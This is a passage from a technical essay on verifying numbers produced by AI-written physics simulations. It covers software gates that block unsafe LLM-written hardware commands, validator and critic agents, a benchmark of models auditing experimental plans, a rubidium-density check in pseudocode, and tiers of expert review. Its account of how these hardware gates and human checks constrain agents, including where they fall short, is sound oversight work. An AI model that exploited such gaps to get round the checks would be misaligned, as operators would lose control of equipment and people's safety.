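A stricter arrangement lets the model choose what to try but never supply a result. Biswas, De and Islam (2026) used this approach to design a directional coupler in *An LLM-Orchestrated Agent for Directional-Coupler Design*. A directional coupler is a pair of parallel light channels on a silicon chip, close enough that light leaks from one into the other. The aim was to find a gap between the channels and a length that would send exactly half of the light across.

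1. A small language model, Qwen 2.5, proposes a gap between the channels.
2. Fixed checks reject the proposal if it is outside the permitted range or doesn't advance the search.
3. A physics solver calculates how strongly the channels interact at that gap, and a formula gives the length.
4. A second solver simulates light passing through couplers of several lengths near that value.
5. Ordinary code fits a curve to the results and corrects the length.

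Only the code can mark a design as converged, though the model can suggest stopping. A poor suggestion may waste a step but can't put a false number into the result.

At the first calculated length, 79% of the light crossed over instead of 50%. An order-of-magnitude check would have missed this error, but the second solver caught it. In the simulation, the channels ran side by side for about 2.8 micrometres more than the nominal length. This extra length was almost the same at every gap, so a single correction was enough. With the corrected length, 49.8% of the light crossed over.

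Both solvers use the same simplified two-dimensional model of the chip, so a mistake in that model would affect both. Biswas and colleagues describe the result as self-consistent, not as a prediction for a real chip. Neither of the two representative runs listed in the paper met the convergence test. One reached its limit of ten steps, and the model ended the other after four. The code still returned a usable design both times.

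Anubuddhi could use the same division of labour. If the model had to call a tested function for rubidium density, it could not leave out a constant, though it could still enter the wrong temperature or isotope. Rithvik similarly recommends that scientific AI systems offer tested physics modules instead of having models write numerical methods from scratch.

### A gate in front of the equipment

A wrong number can do more harm when a model controls real equipment. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, let Claude Opus 4.8 write control programs for an experiment at Duke University. The apparatus holds charged atoms in place with electric fields and controls them with lasers. No command can reach the equipment without an authorization for exactly that command. For most programs, software decides whether to give it:

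1. A scanner looks for forbidden operations in the code.
2. A simulator on a separate computer runs the program and lists every frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse that it would send.
3. The software compares each value with limits that the operator has set for each device.
4. If every value is within its limits, the program may run. A value beyond a limit blocks it, and a device without any limits sends it to a person for review.

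The team tested the gate on a second control system, at the University of Maryland. The gate approved all 631 realistic calibration programs, so its false-rejection rate for similar programs is probably below 0.5%. It also blocked every direct attempt to exceed a limit, even when the excess built up gradually over a loop. The decision doesn't involve a language model, so the same program always gets the same result.

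The gate protects the equipment but doesn't check whether the physics is right. A laser pulse at a safe power would pass even if its frequency were wrong for the atom. The simulated photon counter always reads zero, so the automatic review can't reliably check programs whose commands depend on what the counter measures. The operator also has to think of every limit. For example, if several channels feed one laser beam, each can be within its own limit while their combined power is too high.

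In the Duke experiment, human operators still caught numerical problems. When the agent measured how long the atom's quantum state survived, they noticed flaws in the curve fits that would have made this time look too long. These flaws could have occurred even if every command behind the measurements was safe.

### A model as auditor

A language model can look for flaws that nobody has written a rule for. *PHYSDOX* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this by having them read complete experimental plans and decide whether each was physically possible. The plans were for physiological sensing, such as measuring muscle activity, heartbeats or breathing, so the results may not carry over to quantum optics, though the task is similar.

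The main test has 683 plans that experts wrote and labelled. Of these, 232 are valid, 74 have a minor issue and 377 have a fatal flaw. Two reviewers labelled each plan independently and agreed on 91.4% of them, and a senior expert settled the rest. Another 5,000 plans, some written by a model, served only to study trends.

Some of the fatal flaws are numerical. One plan samples a muscle signal 500 times per second, but the signal contains frequencies up to 500 hertz and so needs more than 1,000 samples per second. Other flaws are in the layout. In one plan, a metal plate stands between a person and the radar that is supposed to measure their breathing.

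The six models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, two versions of DeepSeek V4 and two of MiMo v2.5. The researchers used each model in four ways:

- They asked for a label directly.
- They asked the model to reason step by step first.
- They asked three times and took a majority vote.
- They added a report from a program that checks some of the physical limits with fixed rules.

The main score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the three labels, so a model can't do well by ignoring the rarer ones. For each label, it combines the share of plans with that label that the model found and how often the model was right when it used the label. DeepSeek V4 Flash with voting scored highest, at 53.0 out of 100, compared with 30.5 for random guessing. A keyword count scored 43.0, but its threshold had been tuned using the test's answers.

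In that best setting, the model missed 20.2% of the fatal flaws, classifying 14.9% of the fatally flawed plans as minor cases and 5.3% as valid. Of the 76 missed flaws, it failed to detect 41 and detected 35 but understated their severity. GPT-5.5 with voting missed fewer fatal flaws, 16.2%, but its overall score was only 38.5.

Liu and colleagues think that the models treat a complete, professional-looking plan as a sign that the experiment will work. The plan with the metal plate, for example, describes the radar equipment and the data analysis in detail. The models had the most trouble finding flaws that take several steps to infer. Averaged over all models and settings, they caught 93% of plans in which a material blocked the signal, but only 35% of those in which the signal was too weak to stand out from the noise.

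Two experts who had not labelled the test caught 96.5% of the fatal flaws, and three graduate students caught 93.8%. People without special training caught 50.9%, less than GPT-5.5 did. A model's review may therefore help a user who doesn't know the field, but it is a poor replacement for a review by someone who does.

#### What the rule report and the votes added

The rule report reduced both false alarms and the detection of fatal flaws. Across the four models in the false-alarm analysis, the average share of valid plans wrongly flagged fell from 23.2% to 14.4%, while average detection of fatal flaws fell from 70.0% to 61.3%, or about 33 more missed flaws out of 377. The report covers only some of the possible flaws, so the models may have treated a clean report as evidence that a plan had no other flaws, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

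The reported false-alarm rates are also inconsistent with the reported accuracy. In the best setting, DeepSeek V4 Flash correctly labelled 301 fatal flaws and, according to the false-alarm analysis, 158 valid plans. That makes at least 459 correct labels, but the reported accuracy of 62.4% corresponds to only 426. If the accuracy is right, the model wrongly flagged at least 46% of the valid plans, not the reported 32%. The same calculation for the four models gives average false-alarm rates of at least 55% without the rule report and at least 45% with it. The rule report may well have reduced false alarms, but their true rate is uncertain.

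When software and a model both check a prediction, it is safer to keep their results separate. The model should not be able to overrule the software when a value breaks a fixed rule, and it should not treat a passing value as approval of the whole plan.

Labels were more often right when repeated answers agreed. In the best setting, all three votes agreed on 335 plans, and 79.7% of those labels were right. The votes split on the other 348, where only 45.7% of the labels were right. A split vote is therefore a good reason to ask a person. Unanimous votes were still wrong about one time in five, since a model can make the same mistake three times.

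The plans contained no simulation output, so the test doesn't show how well a model would judge a calculated photon rate or vapour density. Stronger models have also come out since.

### Validator agents

Some simulation systems include an agent that checks the other agents' work. Li and colleagues' system has seven specialised agents and a coordinator. One agent writes code, another runs it, and a validator looks for physical inconsistencies and results that would change with finer numerical settings. If it finds a problem, the coordinator can order more calculations.

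The researchers ran three models five times on each of three physics tasks. With the full system, 87% of DeepSeek-V3.2's runs and 53% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's got a perfect score. Gemini's average score rose from 0.87 out of 10 for a single agent without documentation to 8.13 for the full system. But the full system added the documentation and all the specialised agents, so the validator's contribution to the improvement is unknown.

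The validator also raised false alarms during development. One task was to calculate the lowest energy of a grid of tiny magnets in a magnetic field of strength h. This energy decreases as h increases, which is easy to see in a very strong field, where the energy per magnet is close to −h. The validator often rejected correct results because it assumed that the energy should increase. The coordinator took many steps to find that the validator was wrong. The false alarms stopped when the researchers switched on the model's reasoning mode.

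*QUANTUMMATTEREXPLORER* (Nys, Jreissaty and Carrasquilla, 2026) describes an agent that maps how the magnetic order of a material changes with its properties. A separate "physics-critic" agent reviews the plan and the conclusions without seeing the main agent's reasoning. The main agent also compares its approximate calculations with exact ones for very small systems. During this validation, it found that 11 early points came from the wrong type of quantum state and that one formula was wrong. It then repeated the affected calculations.

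Here too, the benefit of the critic is unknown, because the researchers tested the agent with and without a set of coding instructions but not with and without the critic. The critic also didn't prevent an important omission, as the agent never identified a phase with a magnetic pattern that repeats every three atoms. The agent measured a value of 2.086 for the spacing of a magnetic pattern but didn't recognise how close this is to 2π/3, or 2.094, which could have pointed to that phase.

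In *QuOptLab*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) rely on measurements instead of a validator's opinion. Their agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, learns to measure the thickness of thin films in a simulated optics laboratory. The agent is given the true thickness of five practice samples, and the researchers test each new method on 20 others. In the ordinary-light run that improved most, the typical error fell from about 2.7 to 0.26 nanometres over six rounds. Because the test samples are separate, the agent can't succeed just by adjusting its method to fit known answers. However, any error in the simulation's physics would affect the practice and test samples alike.

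None of these three studies measured the benefit of a validator. To do so, researchers could plant known errors in some simulations, leave others correct, and run the same system with and without the validator. They could then count the errors the validator catches and the correct results it rejects, and measure the extra computing time.

### The 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, a widely shared post on X announced that an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics*, by a computer scientist who works with astronomers (Durrett, 2026), objects that many of these are the AI's own errors.

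The post reported an audit of about 50,000 papers. According to Durrett, most got only a shallow screening for signs such as copied text, chatbot phrases and retractions. That screening found very little. The 872 major errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, including the 200 most cited. That is about 1.3 per paper, a rate high enough to raise doubts about both the papers and the auditor.

Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, examined a few of the audit's claims. The first concerned a 2015 paper on how the chemical make-up of galaxies changes over time. According to the audit, the simulations agreed with observations only because the paper had mixed different ways of calibrating the data. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and didn't consider it an error. The audit's suggested correction also relied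 heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid. Torrey had co-written one of the studies that the audit cited against the paper, so he had no obvious reason to defend it.

These objections cover only a few of the 872 claims, so they don't show how many of the others are wrong. AI audits have done better elsewhere. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers. The AI reported mistakes in five of them, and all five were real. The checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025), which looks for mistakes in published AI research, proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified.

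An auditor is more helpful when it supplies something a person can verify. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports on an AI search for counterexamples, specific cases where a mathematical statement fails. Among 656 papers posted before August 2026, the search found a major problem in about 6% and a minor one in 30%. A mathematician can settle the matter by working through a counterexample, whereas Torrey had to judge whether a paper had described its evidence fairly.

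An AI that audits a simulation should therefore report the value, the limit it breaks, the source of the limit and the calculation that connects them. A user can confirm in a few seconds that "2.7 × 10⁹ counts per second times a dead time of 50 nanoseconds is 135, and it must be below 1", but if the AI reports only that "the pair rate seems unrealistic", the user has to find the limit and do the calculation.

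### A rule for rubidium density

A program can apply a rule like this without a language model. The pseudocode below checks the density of rubidium vapour in a sealed cell that contains liquid metal. It uses Steck's formula and accepts values within half an order of magnitude of the reference.

```
RULE rubidium_density(n, T, fraction)

  n         density of the isotope, with its unit
  T         temperature of the cell, with its unit
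  fraction  1 for a pure cell,
            0.278 for rubidium-87 in natural rubidium

  IF an input or a unit is missing:
      RETURN "no verdict: ask a person"

  convert n to atoms per cubic centimetre
  convert T to kelvin

  IF n is not a finite number, or n <= 0:
      RETURN "fail"

  IF T < 313 or T > 550:
      RETURN "no verdict: formula does not apply"

  P = 133.3 * 10^(7.193 - 4040/T)              in pascals
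  reference = fraction * P / (1.381e-23 * T) / 1e6
  distance = log10(n / reference)

  save n, T, fraction, reference and distance for the user

  IF |distance| > 0.5:
      RETURN "fail"
  RETURN "pass"
```

The rule has three possible results because a missing unit or an unsuitable temperature shouldn't count as a pass. The model receives only the result, and the reference value goes into a file for the user, so the model can't copy it. The rule also needs its own copy of the formula, because taking the pressure from the simulation would repeat any mistake there.

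Before relying on a rule, the user should test it on some values that ought to pass and some that ought to fail.

| Test value (atoms per cm³) | Cell | Reference | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,030 | Pure, 50 °C | 1.47 × 10¹¹ | −6.96 | Fail |
| 1.1 × 10¹¹ | Pure, 50 °C | 1.47 × 10¹¹ | −0.13 | Pass |
| 1.47 × 10¹¹ | Natural, 50 °C | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ | +0.56 | Fail |
| 3.2 × 10⁸ | Pure, 70 °C | 7.4 × 10¹¹ | −3.36 | Fail |
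| 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | Pure, 25 °C | – | – | No verdict |

The first value is from Anubuddhi's EIT simulation, and the second comes from the older vapour pressure formula. The third would be right for pure rubidium-87 but is 3.6 times too high for a cell of natural rubidium. The fourth is from Rithvik's example of a database warning. The last is a realistic density, but rubidium is solid at 25 °C, so the rule would need a different formula.

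If the EIT program used the right density, it would pass this rule but still calculate an optical depth of 3,200. The optical depth therefore needs its own rule that accounts for the spectral line and the motion of the atoms.

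## When an expert must review a value before it is used in the laboratory

Rithvik concludes that Anubuddhi's numerical predictions require expert review. But one design can contain dozens of numbers, and most of them don't justify an expert's time. In the earlier made-up example, 135 of 1,000 values failed a quick check. At half an hour per value, an expert would need about 68 hours to review those 135, and 500 hours to review all 1,000.

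To decide which predicted values need expert review, it helps to ask how much the experiment relies on each value and what happens if it is wrong.

### Reliance and consequence

Both questions come from published frameworks for judging computer models. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) calls them "model influence" and "decision consequence" and combines them into one risk rating.

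It gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, an AI system uses images to check whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume would also be serious, but the manufacturer measures a sample from every batch as well, so the model's influence is low and the risk is only medium.

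The vial example is more useful for a laboratory because an independent measurement lowers the risk without changing the model. FDA also rates the consequence without regard to the model, so a user can't call a wrong voltage harmless just because the simulation seems good.

The FDA adapted these ideas from V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers developed for physics-based models of medical devices. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) takes a similar approach. According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide from the vendor Validas, the NASA standard sorts simulations into red, yellow and green levels based on their influence and the possible harm to people, equipment, finances and the mission. Engineers must apply the standard to red simulations and may choose to apply it to yellow ones. NASA's handbook for the previous version adds that the standard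 can apply to a simulation of any size, so even a 20-line script would have to meet it in full if the script's influence and possible harm were great enough.

None of these frameworks covers AI-written simulations of laboratory experiments. V&V 40 is for medical devices, NASA's standard is for its own programmes, and FDA's guidance is for evidence about drugs. FDA's guidance is also a draft, which the agency still labelled "Not for implementation" in June 2026. FDA's drug centre plans new guidance on AI, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, but this may not be the final version of the 2025 draft. NASA's (2026) draft handbook for its current standard runs to 175 pages, which is long for checking a single value such as the position of a delay stage.

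A laboratory can still use the two questions. Reliance is low if another measurement or source would reveal an error before it did damage, and high if the prediction is the only basis for the decision. The consequence is low if an error would waste an hour or two and break nothing. It is high if an error could injure someone, destroy equipment or lose money the laboratory can't recover.

| | Low consequence | High consequence |
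|---|---|---|
| Low reliance | Quick check | Quick check, then a cautious trial |
| High reliance | Quick check, then a cautious trial | Expert signs off |

The exception is a value that could injure someone if it were wrong. A qualified person should sign off on it even when reliance is low, because an eye injury can't be undone, whereas a manufacturer can measure a badly filled vial and reject it.

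### The rule applied to six decisions

The table applies the rule to typical decisions in an optics laboratory.

| Decision | Reliance on the prediction | If the value is wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a delay stage | Low, since a scan finds the right position | Lost time | Quick check |
| Cell temperature within the rated range | Low, since the transmitted light reveals the density | Lost time | Quick check |
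| Laser power onto a single-photon detector | Low, if a power meter measures the light first | Damaged detector | Low-power trial first |
| Laser power near people's eyes | Any | Permanent injury | Expert signs off |
| High voltage | Any | Electric shock or a destroyed device | Expert signs off |
| Purchase of a costly component | High, since there is nothing to test before it arrives | Wasted money and a long delay | Expert signs off |

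Anubuddhi's Hong-Ou-Mandel design has a delay stage with 100 mm of travel, and the simulated dip in coincidences is 437 femtoseconds wide. Light covers 131 micrometres in that time. If the stage sends the light out and back, the dip takes up about 66 micrometres of travel, and steps of 20 micrometres would put about three points in it. A scan of the whole range would need 5,000 steps. At one second per step, that would take less than an hour and a half, so even a completely wrong prediction would waste no more time than that, provided the dip is within the stage's range.

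**Cell temperature.** A quick check is enough only within the cell's manufacturer-approved temperature range. Suppose a user asked the faulty EIT program how hot the cell must be to contain 1.47 × 10¹¹ atoms per cubic centimetre. The program's densities are about 9 million times too low, so it would return a temperature at which the true density is about 9 million times higher than the user wanted. That temperature is about 510 °C, based on extrapolating the vapour pressure formula far beyond its tested range, while the correct temperature is 50 °C. The controller in the design stops at 80 °C, which would protect the cell even if nobody noticed the mistake.

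The main danger to the detector is leftover pump light. Anubuddhi's design for a source of entangled pairs uses a 50-milliwatt pump laser, which emits about 10¹⁷ photons per second. Each detector has two filters in front of it that each pass one millionth of the pump light, so together they would let through about 100,000 photons per second, which a SPAD can handle. With only one filter, 10¹¹ photons per second could reach the detector, about 5,000 times more than it can count. Whether this would damage it depends on the detector model, so the user needs the absolute maximum from the data sheet. A power meter in the detector's place can measure the leftover light before anyone switches the detector on.

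The laboratory's laser safety officer, who may know little about entanglement, must review any laser power that could injure the eye. A continuous visible beam above 5 milliwatts belongs to class 3B or higher, for which direct exposure can cause eye injury. The pump laser in the hyperentangled design has a power of 300 milliwatts. The eye hardly sees the 780-nanometre light from the 50-milliwatt coupling laser in the EIT design, so a person might not look away in time. Goggles that block 405 nanometres may also let 780 nanometres through. A low-power trial can't replace the officer's approval, because a stray reflection that is harmless at 1 milliwatt follows the same path at 300 milliwatts, when it could injure someone's eye.

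**High voltage.** Devices that switch the polarisation of light can need anything from a few volts to several thousand, depending on their type. Anubuddhi's BB84 design includes such a device but doesn't give its voltage, so a model asked to supply one could easily pick a value for the wrong type. The device stores energy equal to ½CV², where C is its capacitance and V is the voltage, so a tenfold error in the voltage causes a hundredfold error in the energy.

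An expert must review a prediction before the laboratory buys equipment based on it. A laboratory that believed the predicted 2.7 billion counts per second might buy an array of superconducting detectors, when ordinary SPADs would be enough for a realistic pair rate. The expert also has to review the design, because the EIT design would lead the laboratory to buy a 780-nanometre laser when it needs a second one at 795. If the laboratory borrows a component or tests a sample, it relies less on the prediction and may not need the expert's sign-off.

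### Reasons to ask whatever the stakes

Some warning signs justify a review even if an error would do little harm. In that case, the review can be five minutes with a colleague who knows the subject.

- **A value fails a check.** Even if the user finds the cause, the error may have hidden others. The low rubidium density hid two errors in the cross-section.
- **There is no reference value.** The user then has nothing to compare the prediction with, and its plausibility is only an impression.
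- **The experiment is in a new regime.** A formula may no longer hold there. Anubuddhi's GHZ program applied a formula for rare coincidences to a source that produced 31 pairs in every time window.
- **The program contains an unexplained constant.** The coupling constant of 0.3 in the frequency converter is an example.
- **The result changes when the model repeats the calculation.** The user can make the same request in a new conversation and compare the answers.

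Random noise causes small changes between runs, but it shouldn't turn a count of about 3,000 into 300 or 30,000. Even a stable result is only weak evidence that the value is right.

### What to give the reviewer

The reviewer needs enough material to reconstruct the calculation without guessing:

- the decision that depends on the value, and how accurate the value must be
- the design, the original request, and the name and version of the model
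- the code, with every intermediate value and its unit
- the reference values, with their sources and conditions
- the results of all checks, including failed ones and any changes made afterwards
- the limits of the equipment
- a list of what nobody has checked

The required accuracy depends on the decision the value will inform. The FDA similarly ties a model's credibility to a particular use and recommends stricter acceptance criteria when the risk is higher. An approval should therefore name the use it covers, and an expert should review the value again if the wavelength, crystal or laser power changes.

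It is best to send the expert the design first and the predicted value later. The pathologists who saw an AI's estimate gave it almost as much weight as their own earlier estimate, and a physicist who sees the model's number first may also be drawn towards it.

### What the reviewer does

The reviewer compares the value with a reference and also works out what it should be from the experiment's design, rather than from the code. For a photon source, the reviewer follows the light from the laser to the crystal, the filters and the detectors, and writes down the formula and inputs for each step. A reviewer who read the code first could easily accept the program's choice of steps and overlook any it left out.

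The next task is to test the assumptions. *Solving tricky quantum optics problems with assistance from large language models* (Pandey, Hebbe Madhusudhana and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual tools: checking units, limiting cases, symmetries and conservation laws; solving similar problems with known answers; and solving the same problem in several ways.

One of their own problems shows what a limiting case can reveal. A field drives atoms back and forth between two states, A and B, at a Rabi frequency Ω. All the atoms start in A. Without any decay, the share in B is sin²(Ωt/2), which rises and falls regularly. Now suppose that atoms also leave both states at the same rate Γ, much faster than the field drives them. An AI model described a small population in B that soon disappears. This is roughly right, but it misses an important feature. Because both states decay equally, the decay is only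 a common factor:

share in B = e^(−Γt) sin²(Ωt/2)

The share in B still returns to zero at the same times as without decay. Physicists call this the Burshtein effect, and it lets them measure the coupling between the two states even though both decay quickly. A reviewer could find the omission by setting the two decay rates equal and dividing out the exponential.

The expert's correction is exact, but whether a laboratory can use it depends on the ratio of Γ to Ω, so an order-of-magnitude check is useful here too. If Γ is ten times Ω, the exponential has fallen to about 10⁻²⁷ by the time the share in B first returns to zero, which is too small for any ordinary experiment to detect. If Γ equals Ω, it is about 0.002, which a careful measurement might resolve.

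The reviewer then calculates the value by a different method, with inputs from a different source. Running the same code on another computer doesn't count as an independent check. Asking another language model is better, but both models may have learned the same misconception from the same textbooks.

### A staged first measurement

A review ends with a plan for the first measurement, which starts at a setting where an error would do no harm. For the hyperentangled source, a filter can dim the pump beam from 300 milliwatts to 1 milliwatt. If the simulation were right, each detector would then receive enough light for 9 million counts per second, but would register only about 6 million because of dead time. With a realistic pair rate, it would register about 490 per second. A one-second measurement would distinguish the two predictions.

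1. Block the pump beam and record the background. The SPADs in Anubuddhi's designs typically have 25 to 100 dark counts per second.
2. Put a power meter in place of each detector and confirm that the remaining pump light is within the detector's limit.
3. Install the detectors, set the pump to 1 milliwatt and compare the counts with a range written down beforehand, such as 100 to 5,000 per second.
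4. Raise the power in steps of about three, to 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 milliwatts. After subtracting the background, the counts should also roughly triple each time.
5. Stop if a detector exceeds a million counts per second or the counts no longer follow the power.

Coincidences provide a further test, because true ones should triple at each step while accidental ones should rise about ninefold. If leftover pump light causes most of the counts, the single counts will still rise with the power, but there will be few true coincidences.

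The staged plan also makes the expert's job easier. The expert only has to judge whether the first step is safe and whether the stopping rules would catch a problem in time, rather than guarantee a value at full power.

### How QuEra supervises AI near its hardware

QuEra builds quantum computers that hold single atoms in focused laser beams. *Teaching AI Helpers the House Rules* (July 2026) describes the company's rules for AI-written code. QuEra keeps the rules in the same place as the code and makes them stricter for the parts closest to the hardware. For each change, the AI agent has to report which commands it ran, what passed, what failed, what it didn't check and which lines it wrote. It can't merge changes into protected code without a person.

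QuEra worries most about changes that look reasonable but nobody has tested against the machine's real constraints. A small calibration change could alter how an experiment behaves without causing an error message. The company doesn't report how many mistakes its rules have caught, so their benefit is hard to judge.

A second project let an agent operate equipment directly. The lasers in these machines must stay at an exact frequency, and a disturbance can knock one onto a wrong frequency where it looks stable. Someone then has to return it to the correct frequency. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes giving this problem to Anthropic's Claude on a test system worth about $700,000. Claude could propose a recovery method, try it on the laser and improve it. The equipment's own limits, interlocks and emergency stops applied whatever Claude did, as with the hardware gate for trapped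 ions at Duke.

The agent wrote a fixed program that engineers could inspect, which now runs without a language model. QuEra tested it on seven kinds of disturbance, 100 times each, and it recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials. Recovery took 0.9 to about 14 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for a human expert. The laser also jumped to a wrong frequency on its own 43 times during the project, and the program corrected it every time.

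In 700 trials, the program never reported success when the laser was at the wrong frequency, because it had to confirm the result with a separate measurement of the wavelength. With no false reports in that many trials, their true rate is probably below about 0.4% for similar disturbances. QuEra attributes all five failures to one cause in the test equipment, so they are not evidence of how often other faults would occur.

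During development, the project's laser specialist, Evgeny Ostroumov, more than once stopped the agent from pursuing something that looked right but wasn't. QuEra ran the tests itself, and The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* reports that the pilot covered only one subsystem. The 99.3% success rate is for a tested program with a narrow task, so it doesn't apply to an agent that decides what to do as it runs the equipment.

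### Experts get things wrong too

Pandey and colleagues describe a problem that even specialists get wrong. A third of the atoms start in each of three ground sublevels, m = −1, 0 and 1. Polarised light excites some of the atoms to a single upper level, from which they fall back at random into the ground sublevels. The task is to find how many atoms are in each ground sublevel after a long time.

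In the researchers' experience, most physicists first answer that all the atoms end up in m = 0, because the light can't excite atoms from there. The AI gave the same answer. This answer is wrong because the light also can't excite atoms from another dark state, an equal superposition of m = −1 and m = 1. Some physicists notice this state but forget that excited atoms can fall into it, so they get a different wrong answer.

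| Reasoning | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only m = 0 is dark | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The superposition is dark, but no atoms fall into it | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Correct | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Every row adds up to 1, and the largest values differ by only a factor of two, so all three answers would pass an order-of-magnitude check.

This problem shows that an expert and a model can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. We can't tell from it how often experts misjudge ordinary laboratory values, because the researchers chose it because it misleads people and relied on their own experience instead of a survey.

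In other examples, Rithvik praised a simulated visibility for matching a limit that doesn't exist, and the Yale group found many wrong official answers in physics tests. Experts are also scarce. Before QuEra automated the laser recovery, one particular specialist sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night. A reviewer with a long queue may skim, especially if the program is tidy, with clear comments and an attractive plot. It is not clear how often physicists defer to such output.

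Expert review is still worthwhile. In the test of experimental plans, experts found far more of the fatal flaws than untrained people did. But an expert's signature is more useful if it comes with a calculation that someone else can follow.

### When the expert and the model disagree

The expert isn't always right. While Pandey and colleagues were still trying to correct the AI's answer about the two decaying states, an updated model solved the problem on its first attempt. A calculation or measurement, rather than trust in either one, should therefore settle a disagreement between the expert and the AI.

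Many disagreements disappear once both sides define the quantity. For example, one may mean pairs generated in the crystal while the other means pairs detected. If the definitions agree, the user can compare the two sets of intermediate values to find where they first differ. The disagreement often comes from a single constant.

If the disagreement is about the physics, solving the problem in another way can settle it. The three-sublevel problem is simpler if m is measured along the light's polarisation, because the light then excites only atoms in m = 0. The m = −1 and m = 1 states are dark, so each keeps its original third of the atoms and gains half of the remaining third, ending with 1/2. Along the original direction, half of the atoms are in m = 0 and half are in the dark superposition, which divides equally between m = −1 and m = 1. The populations of m = −1, 0 and 1 are therefore 1/4,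 1/2 and 1/4. The researchers had the AI solve this version and convert its answer back, and it then acknowledged its earlier mistake.

A measurement is sometimes quicker than expert review. The EIT simulation predicts that the rubidium cell transmits 99.97% of the probe light without the coupling laser, while the corrected calculation gives 0.4% for a weak probe. Even if the corrected optical depth were three times too high, the cell would transmit only about 15%. Measuring the transmission with a dimmed probe laser and a photodiode would therefore be enough to distinguish between the two predictions.

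An AI's settings and an expert's should be compared using an instrument that neither relied on to choose them. At QuEra, Claude also tuned the laser's feedback system, which has 12 settings that affect one another. The company compared the result with a specialist's manual tuning, using an instrument that Claude had not used to choose its settings. The two were equally good over most of the frequency range, but the specialist's settings had left a resonance near 220 kilohertz, where the feedback added noise instead of removing it. Claude's settings reduced this noise about a thousandfold. The specialist's usual instruments didn't show the resonance, so checking them again would not have resolved the disagreement.

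Even measurements can conflict. Pandey and colleagues discuss a form of laser action without mirrors, in which atoms send light back towards the pump laser at nearly the pump's frequency. Experimenters in Ashtarak, Armenia, reported seeing it, but a laboratory in Mainz, Germany, could not reproduce the result. Later theory suggests that the original calculations were too simple for the high laser power such an experiment needs. The next step in a case like this is to compare the experimental conditions, including the density of the atoms, the laser power and the shape of the beam, and then repeat the measurement with as many of them matched as possible.

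Until someone settles the disagreement, the laboratory can plan for both values. It can choose filters and safety limits for the higher predicted power, start the first measurement at a level that is safe under either prediction, and postpone any purchase that makes sense under only one.
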